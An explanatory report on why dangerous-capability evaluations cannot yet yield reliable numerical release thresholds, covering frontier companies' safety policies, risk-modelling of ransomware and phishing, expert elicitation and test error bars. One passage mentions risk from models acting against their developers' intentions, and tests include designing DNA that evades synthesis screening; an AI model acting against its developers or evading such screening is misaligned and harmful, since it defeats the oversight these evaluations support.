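# Why tests cannot yet set reliable numerical thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

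## What capability thresholds are and what they were meant to do

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards on a model or restricts its release. The abilities covered could contribute to very large harms: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing the work of AI researchers and so speeding up AI development. To find out whether a new model has reached a threshold, companies run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The results inform the decision to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back.

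Many safety rules rely on a numerical limit. The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood works because a breathalyser can measure the alcohol and decades of crash statistics link that measurement to danger on the road. AI companies have policies and tests, but no test score that separates models that are safe to release from those that are too dangerous.

### The if-then commitment

The thresholds are part of what people in the field call an if-then commitment, a company's promise that if a model reaches a described capability, stated safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research institute. OpenAI followed in December 2023,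 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the first version of that company's policy to May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

Capability thresholds appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI could still agree to act if a model reached one. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, made this point in a 2025 request for research proposals. Some experts expected AI agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything soon, and others expected modest effects in a few areas. Someone who doubts that a language model will ever help build a weapon gives up little by agreeing to act if one does.

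The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were already working. To apply this rule, the company had to know whether a model had passed a threshold.

The original 2023 policy took a fairly mechanical approach. It relied on evaluations specified in advance, a three-month testing cycle, and a fixed allowance of 1% of compute for elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. As a buffer, a model was supposed to be far enough below a threshold that scaling it up sixfold would not carry it across. Had this worked, test results would have shown fairly directly how close a model was to a threshold.

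The "then" half of the promise has also loosened. Up to 2025, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which careless developers would determine the pace of development if careful ones paused.

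### One release from test to publication

In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, the general version, has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, describes the assessment from start to finish.

Testing started before training was over. Anthropic's evaluators worked with several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and watched the trend across them as well as the results of the release candidate. One snapshot was a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. The evaluators needed it because the ordinary model turned down many questions about weapons, and a refusal looks like ignorance in a score. (Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused.)

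The evidence came partly from automated tests and from uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available resources. Specialists in biological and chemical defence also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated what they got, and outside organisations, including METR, did their own assessments. Anthropic may skip the expensive parts of this work for models that do not advance the frontier.

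Anthropic then wrote a determination for each threshold. The first threshold is whether a model can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed it, but treated Mythos 5.1 as having done so because it had already treated weaker models that way. The second is whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot, and gave qualitative reasons rather than scores: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and errors that only an expert would catch. It still applied wider biological safeguards than the second determination required, so neither threshold worked as an on-off switch.

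An accountable person then has to decide, and at Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. The company also produces risk reports every three to six months that cover all its models together. Staff experts draft each report, colleagues critique it, and the chief executive and the officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. They need explicit approval from those two bodies only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

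Finally the company publishes the system card alongside the model. Readers learn of the determination when the model becomes available, and not before.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it reaches the level of real concern. These thresholds can combine test results with expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the level of concern and draws up a response plan. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the capability still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also means that the number on the test is provisional and that the company decides based on its judgement of how distant the capability is.

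### Ruling out and ruling in

An easy test can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability (rule it out), but not that the model has it (rule it in).

Suppose biologists agree that producing a certain virus requires knowing how to keep a cell culture alive, and an evaluator writes fifty basic questions about cell culture. If a model gets most of them wrong even after the testers have done their best to help it, it cannot guide a novice through the whole process. But a perfect score would show only that this one obstacle is gone. The model may still be no help in obtaining materials, recognizing a failed experiment, or teaching a beginner hands-on technique.

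Some arithmetic with invented figures makes the asymmetry plain. Say the evaluators start with a 10% suspicion that a model has the dangerous capability. Every model that has it would pass the quiz, and so would 80% of models that do not. If the model fails, the suspicion drops to zero. If it passes, the new probability is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12.

Passing the test raises the estimate from 10% to 12%. If the test were so hard that only 5% of harmless models passed, the same calculation would give about 69%, which would be worth acting on. But evaluators do not know these pass rates for real tests. To measure them, they would need models already known to be dangerous or harmless, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

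Industry practice follows the same logic. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, describes tests for "bottlenecks", skills that experts think an ordinary person lacks and would need to cause a catastrophe. If the model lacks the skill, the bottleneck remains and the risk is low. If the model has it, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or run a more realistic and more expensive test, but does not conclude from the result that the model is dangerous.

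This was workable while models failed the tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 0.221. From that and the model's other automated results, Anthropic concluded only that its capabilities "may cross" the threshold for known weapons. The test could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not show that it had.

Companies have responded by taking precautions when they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its highest cybersecurity level. OpenAI therefore tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September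 1 that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so. Tests can therefore confirm that a model has reached a threshold, at least in a field where it can attack a test system and evaluators can see whether the attack works, but nobody can run the corresponding experiment with a pandemic.

### The thresholds in force

The table gives the main thresholds for weapons and for AI research, shortened from the companies' wording. OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for High capability and even during development for Critical capability. The wording of its High level for AI research comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's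 labels for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Company and policy version | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. **CB-2:** substitutes for the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones. | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. |
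| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | **High:** gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. | **High:** has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale (wording of version 3.0, September 2025). A lower "tracked" level covers lesser but still significant risks. | Research abilities that could, if badly managed, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. |

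These thresholds are defined almost entirely in words rather than numbers. They depend on terms such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which two competent people can read differently. The baseline also varies. OpenAI measures uplift to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's definition of CB-2 suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore provide different amounts of uplift under different policies, even if everyone agreed on the test results.

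Anthropic is more precise about the people involved in CB-2. The team might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists the model would replace number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and the harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. These details narrow the scenario considerably, but they do not identify a test and a score that would show a model had reached CB-2.

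Anthropic's AI research threshold contains numbers. Replacing the research staff "at competitive costs" means within a factor of five. Doubling the pace of progress means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times; two such years in one would give 9 × 9 = 81 times. The threshold also requires that AI, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly explains much of the doubling. These figures describe a state of the world, and deciding whether it has arrived requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which no test of a model provides.

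The definitions are also still changing. In March 2025 Anthropic had a separate, lower threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The current policy has only the more demanding threshold, which the company revised in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

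Some companies deliberately define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. In its policy, as quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of these risks is at an early stage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, are exceptions that rely heavily on benchmark scores.

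### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make the voluntary policies mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework. The clause on thresholds, as METR reproduces it, requires a description of those "used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the developer chooses the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is modeled on the California law and also requires large developers to publish a framework.

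Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. But signatories define the tiers themselves, and the passage containing these requirements sets no value for any of them.

Even when a threshold is numerical, the test results may not be usable. Anthropic attaches a range of test scores to its tier for harmful manipulation, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within that range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models now score too high for it to distinguish between them) and because the targets of the persuasion were simulated people.

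### Early warnings about the tests

Doubts about the method are nearly as old as the policies. In January 2024, *We need a Science of Evals*, an essay from Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, argued that evaluation lacked the rigour that high-stakes decisions would demand. By October of that year, Anthropic had replaced the sixfold buffer and the evaluations fixed in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. In its review of the policy's first year, it also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. On the same page, Anthropic (2026) has since conceded that ruling out its AI research threshold takes more subjective judgement than it would like.

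The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, an assessment by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named the problem the "evaluation gap". It called current methods of risk assessment immature, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quoted in its request for proposals. The 2026 edition used "evaluation gap" again, to describe the failure of benchmark results to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

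Open Philanthropy's request for proposals was the most specific of these warnings, and it offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million. The foundation wrote that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. It wanted tests hard enough to show that a danger is present, a better understanding of how capabilities grow, and workable access for outside evaluators. Its strict criteria for a good test were that scores, high or low, should match performance on the real task and that the test should include the hardest steps a given threat requires. More than a year after Anthropic's policy took effect, the foundation still listed as an open question how to establish clear, measurable thresholds for the minimum capability sufficient to enable serious harm.

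## Why a tolerable level of harm does not translate into a test score

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is the maximum probability or expected amount of harm that a company or government will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. To turn that into a limit on a test score, someone has to choose X and Y and then work out which score corresponds to them.

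The three authors, all at GovAI, also consider thresholds for computing power, which the law already uses. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their developers trained them with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can measure this easily, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do and a worse one to the harm it may cause. Capability tests are a better guide to harm but are harder to run well. Estimates of the harm itself are the most relevant of the three measures but also the least reliable.

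Koessler and colleagues would still start by setting a tolerable level of harm. A company that sets its thresholds for biology, hacking and persuasion separately may unknowingly accept far more danger in one field than in another. Expected deaths or dollar losses put all three on one scale. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator who limits harm need not prescribe specific safeguards, which may be outdated in a year.

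The main objection is that nobody can estimate the harm well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who wants to attack what. A company whose release depends on a low estimate also has a reason to produce one, and uncertain inputs make a low estimate easier to justify. The authors suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. For now they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding. They would not make either a strict rule while the estimates are this poor.

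### From tolerated harm to a score

Setting a capability threshold this way takes a derivation. The company starts with the tolerated harm and works out how much more successful attackers could become before they exceeded it. That is the tolerated uplift. Then it looks for the test score at which a model provides that much uplift. The basic formula is

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

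In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 500 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is 500 × 0.02 × $5 million = $50 million a year. The government is willing to tolerate $150 million a year. If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, the chance of success can rise to 6%, so the tolerated uplift is a factor of three. If experts believe that a model triples attackers' success rate once it can solve 60% of the tasks in some hacking test, the threshold is a score of 60%.

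That number could be far off, even though a company could put it in its policy today. Suppose four of the inputs could each be too high or too low by a factor of three: the number of attempts, the original chance of success, the harm per success, and the uplift that a score of 60% implies. The true uplift could then be anything from no help at all to a ninefold improvement.

If the four errors are independent, some will partly cancel, so the combined error is smaller than a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. On a logarithmic scale, the squares of independent errors in a product add up, so four equal errors combine to √4 = 2 times the size of one. A factor of three therefore becomes a factor of 3² = 9, and the harm at a score of 60% could be anywhere from about $17 million to $1.35 billion a year.

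A safety margin does not solve this, because the three remaining inputs leave the original $50 million uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power √3). The true figure might already be $335 million without any AI model, so no score is low enough to ensure that the total stays under $150 million.

The government could instead express its tolerance as a ratio and say that a model may at most triple the harm. If the model affects only the chance of success, the baseline figures cancel out and only the uplift is uncertain. But a ratio doesn't reflect how much harm there was to begin with. Koessler and colleagues give the example of heart attacks and shark attacks. If deaths from both rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for nearly all of the extra deaths. They want a threshold to cover the absolute increase in harm that AI causes, which can't be calculated without the uncertain baseline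 figures.

The errors are also probably not independent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. A tool like that raises the chance of success, the number of attempts and probably the number of people who try, so anyone who misjudges how useful it is will get all three wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case where all four errors are perfectly correlated, the ninefold error becomes 81-fold.

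Expected harm also fails to distinguish a small chance of catastrophe from smaller, certain losses. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million, the same as 20 certain losses of $5 million each. Few governments would treat the two alike, so they may not want to set a single limit on average harm.

### What aviation and nuclear power have

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

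Engineers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can run pumps, valves and sensors until they break, count the failures, and calculate how often the failures would coincide. If an aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation assumes the failures are independent, and accident records help show when they are not. Both industries have had decades to correct their figures this way.

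Nuclear regulators rely on expert judgement too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for asking experts to link test results to risk, since the relationship between the two is too complex to calculate directly. But AI misuse requires more judgement, because experts have to predict how criminals will behave with a new tool, whereas for a reactor they fill gaps between measured failure rates. Unlike reactor parts, criminals also change their methods when defences change.

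Even in these industries, the tolerated level of harm is far from settled. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That is a 100,000-fold difference before anyone has estimated a risk. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from someone else, but maritime regulators were more systematic. They calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the benefit of a scientific advance never reaches the company whose model contributed to it.

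The period over which harm is counted also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months of a release would fit the business calendar, but it would exclude harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

### A ransomware model from start to finish

Cybersecurity is the best place to try the derivation for AI. Evaluators can measure hacking ability almost directly by letting a model attack a test system, and police and security companies keep records of real attacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as expert panels, lists AI-enabled cyber offence among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling.

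Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models at SaferAI, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by states. The most detailed one covers ransomware attacks on firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. In it, a criminal group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands money. The paper first estimates the yearly harm these attacks would cause if AI gave attackers no real help.

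| Input | Best estimate | Low and high estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | set separately for each step |
| Average ransom paid per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying these gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

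The figure of ten groups rests on a chain of assumptions. The estimate starts with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It assumes that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups target firms of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That gives about nine groups, rounded to ten. If everything else were right, the yearly harm would be $10 million if the true number were one and $410 million if it were 40.

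Attempts are even harder to estimate, because sources count different things. One worldwide total of ransomware attempts implies that each criminal makes about 160,000 a year and succeeds only a handful of times. That total probably includes every phishing email or automated scan, so the estimate of 200 attempts is based instead on how many serious attempts a group of ten has time for, compared with records of successful attacks.

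To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 kinds of step. The attackers have to succeed at every step in the scenario, so the overall chance is the product of the estimates for each step. These included 65% for moving between machines in the network, 90% for collecting the files and 80% for the final encryption. Multiplying all the estimates gave 6.4%.

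The result passes a rough check. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, the model implies ransom payments of about $600 million a year, compared with an industry count of $813 million for 2024. This does not confirm the separate inputs, because an underestimate of the number of groups and an overestimate of their attempts could offset each other. Still, few other areas of AI risk allow even this much checking.

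Murray and colleagues then had to connect the model to test scores. They linked each input to either Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. BountyBench was a natural choice for breaking in, but neither test fitted ransom negotiations. The researchers chose Cybench there because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a criminal could encrypt a victim's files, but they noted that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either test.

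There are no data on how much a given score changes any of these inputs. Trials with human participants could supply some, but they are expensive and cover only models that already exist. The researchers therefore asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, an expert had to imagine an AI able to solve a certain task and every easier one, then give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons with one another and estimated again. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, this could mean 50 sets of estimates per person, although the researchers skipped steps at which attackers already nearly always succeed.

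A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. In each of many runs, it picked one expert, drew a random value for each input from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The output is a spread of possible yearly losses rather than one figure.

The experts disagreed most about quantities: how many groups there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. These estimates were further apart when the imagined AI could solve more difficult tasks. The experts' stated uncertainty was not a reliable guide to who was likely to be wrong, because those whose estimates were far from everyone else's did not consistently give wider ranges. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently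 by overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

These differences matter for a threshold because a few high estimates can determine the average. In the simulation based on the human experts, the average total loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. A company using expected harm would be relying largely on the estimates of its most pessimistic experts, which fall in the part of the range where the experts had the least evidence.

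A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. With the same test scores, the full calculation could give an increase in total harm more than ten times as large using the human experts' estimates as using the model's.

The language model's estimates also suggest that a score may reveal little. The best AI system of the time solved 12.5% of BountyBench. With help from an AI at that level, the attackers' most likely chance of breaking in was 66%, with a range of 18% to 93%. With help from an AI that could solve the whole test, it was 77%, with a range of 25% to 92%. The increase was only 11 percentage points, while each range was about 70 points wide. The human experts expected a much steeper rise in total harm, so the test may be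 more informative than these estimates suggest, but there was no outcome data to show who was right.

For the other eight scenarios, the authors had only the language model's estimates. In two of them, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. The authors attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges too narrow to include some of the costliest outcomes. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope their work will help experts identify exactly which input they disagree about, which is difficult when a policy specifies only "significant" uplift.

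### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more flexible way to organise such estimates, called a Bayesian network. The SaferAI models have this form too. Each node in the network is a variable with a set of possible states and a probability for each state. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

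The example network models phishing. Some nodes describe the attack, such as how well an AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as how well email filters work. The final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. The probabilities would come from test results, red-teaming, crime statistics and reports on current attacks, with experts filling the gaps. Each expert's opinion would count as a number of observations, with a higher number for a more confident expert, so that real data could gradually outweigh it. A larger network might output the probabilities that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

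A small calculation shows how new evidence changes the estimated success rate of phishing. In a 2024 experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated AI phishing messages, matching the rate for human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model writes as well as the system in the experiment, and that filters stop 90% of messages (both figures are invented). The expected click rate is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12% = 33%, and since one message in ten gets through, 3.3% of attempts are expected to succeed. If further tests raise the 50% to 90%, the expected success rate rises to about 5%.

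Jackson and colleagues use the network to illustrate the method and do not derive a threshold from it. After reviewing the evidence on phishing, they conclude that "no standardized method yet exists for translating evaluation results into probabilistic estimates". They also write that the point at which a risk becomes intolerable is a question for society rather than statistics.

### Why hacking ability does not determine the harm

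In the phishing example, harm can also fall even as the attacker becomes more capable. In the same 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without a false alarm. If every mailbox had a filter that good, only 1.4% of the more capable attacker's attempts would succeed, less than half the original 3.3%. Real filters will not all perform as well as one in an experiment.

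Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence out of their models, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that criminals have full use of a model's abilities. A company with strong safeguards would need to multiply its harm estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past them, which is also uncertain. A model with a high score and effective filters could contribute less harm than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download and modify.

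Some of the inputs hardly depend on AI. About 30% of ransomware victims pay, according to two of the industry sources that the SaferAI team used, and that share depends on factors such as insurance and whether the backups work. In one large survey, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. Meanwhile, leading models' scores on Cybench rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% by October 2025. A forecast of harm based on Cybench scores alone would have pointed in the wrong direction, although payments might have fallen further without AI.

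A rise in attacks also does not show how much AI contributed. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. The comparison starts before chatbots were in wide use, and the totals do not separate out attacks that used AI. To estimate uplift from crime records, researchers would need to know what criminals would have done without the model.

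### Companies that wrote down numbers

A few companies have nevertheless put numbers in their cyber thresholds. Magic sets one threshold at a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. It sets another at a model with which a talented computer science undergraduate, given three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. These are more precise than "meaningful uplift", and an evaluator could try to measure the cost reduction. But the wording that Jackson and colleagues reproduce doesn't connect a tenfold cost reduction to an amount of harm. To do that, Magic would need to know how many more attacks would happen if they cost a tenth as much.

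A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework also included a number, suggesting that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

xAI had capability thresholds in the draft of its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework came out in August without them. That sequence does not prove that the result caused the change. It does show how little a number in a draft can bind a company, especially when no derivation explains what would go wrong above it.

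xAI's final framework defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar thresholds differ about a hundredfold. Both companies specify a level of harm (X in Koessler and colleagues' terms), but neither says what probability of such an event it would accept (Y).

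Stelling and colleagues found the same gap across the industry. In December 2025 they rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, mainly for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI followed with 16% and xAI with 13%.

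These percentages are imprecise. The raters work at SaferAI, which also developed the standard behind the criteria and helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. They judged companies' published commitments, not their internal practices. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave them 20% and 5%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI rated.

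Regardless of the scoring scale, no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had decided what level of risk to accept. None showed in advance that its capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind came closest, by explaining why certain capabilities call for certain levels of security. But it expressly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from models acting against their developers' intentions, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

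## Automated tests: small samples, saturation and doubtful proxies

A company that had derived a limit on a test score would still have to measure the score accurately. Many of the scores in a system card come from automated tests, which are cheap to run and identical for every model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the biological risk tests that three companies described when releasing models. Automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

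### How a test is built

Evaluators cannot ask a model for a weapon and then test whether it works, so they choose a proxy, a safe task that seems to need the same skills. They also need a grader, which can be an answer key, a computer program or another language model. To interpret the score, they often have human experts do the same task, and then set a cutoff above which they take a result seriously. Anthropic calls a result above its cutoff "notable".

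In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to work out what went wrong in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, made the test with the Center for AI Safety. The July 2026 version, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets the point only if it picks exactly the right ones. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas, averaged 22.1%, according to SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test*. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold.

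The experts' low score is partly due to the all-or-nothing marking. Suppose every question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time. The expert would get all five right on 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of questions. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly would score 0.90⁵ ≈ 59%. If each statement were marked separately, the scores would be 74% and 90%, and the model's lead would shrink from 37 percentage points to 16.

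Anthropic ran five kinds of automated biology test on Mythos 5.1. Three concern known weapons (CB-1), and the other two, both sequence tests, concern novel weapons (CB-2). Several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

| Test | What the model has to do | Line for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | Plan a complex process for acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
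| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot laboratory work | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA synthesis screening | Design DNA that gets past the checks of gene-synthesis companies and would still function | All five grading criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design | Predict how well sequences perform and design better ones | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; a higher line at the best participant | Above the 75th percentile |
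| Virus shell prediction | Predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

Mythos 5.1 reached at least the lower threshold on every automated test except the DNA screening test. Anthropic still concluded only that the model may have reached CB-1, and called the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models of this class.

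### How far chance can move a score

A different set of questions would have produced a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions the evaluators could have written. If a model answers each of *n* independent questions once and gets a share *s* of them right, the standard error of the score is

√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n).

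About 95% of the time, the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the score on all possible questions. For a score of 0.58 on 279 questions, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 279) ≈ 0.03, which gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.64. With the same score on only the 107 questions without images, the range would be 0.49 to 0.67.

Evaluators can ask each question several times, but this reduces only the randomness in the model's answers, not the randomness from the choice of questions. Miller calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. At that limit, the standard error in the example would fall from 3 points to about 1.7.

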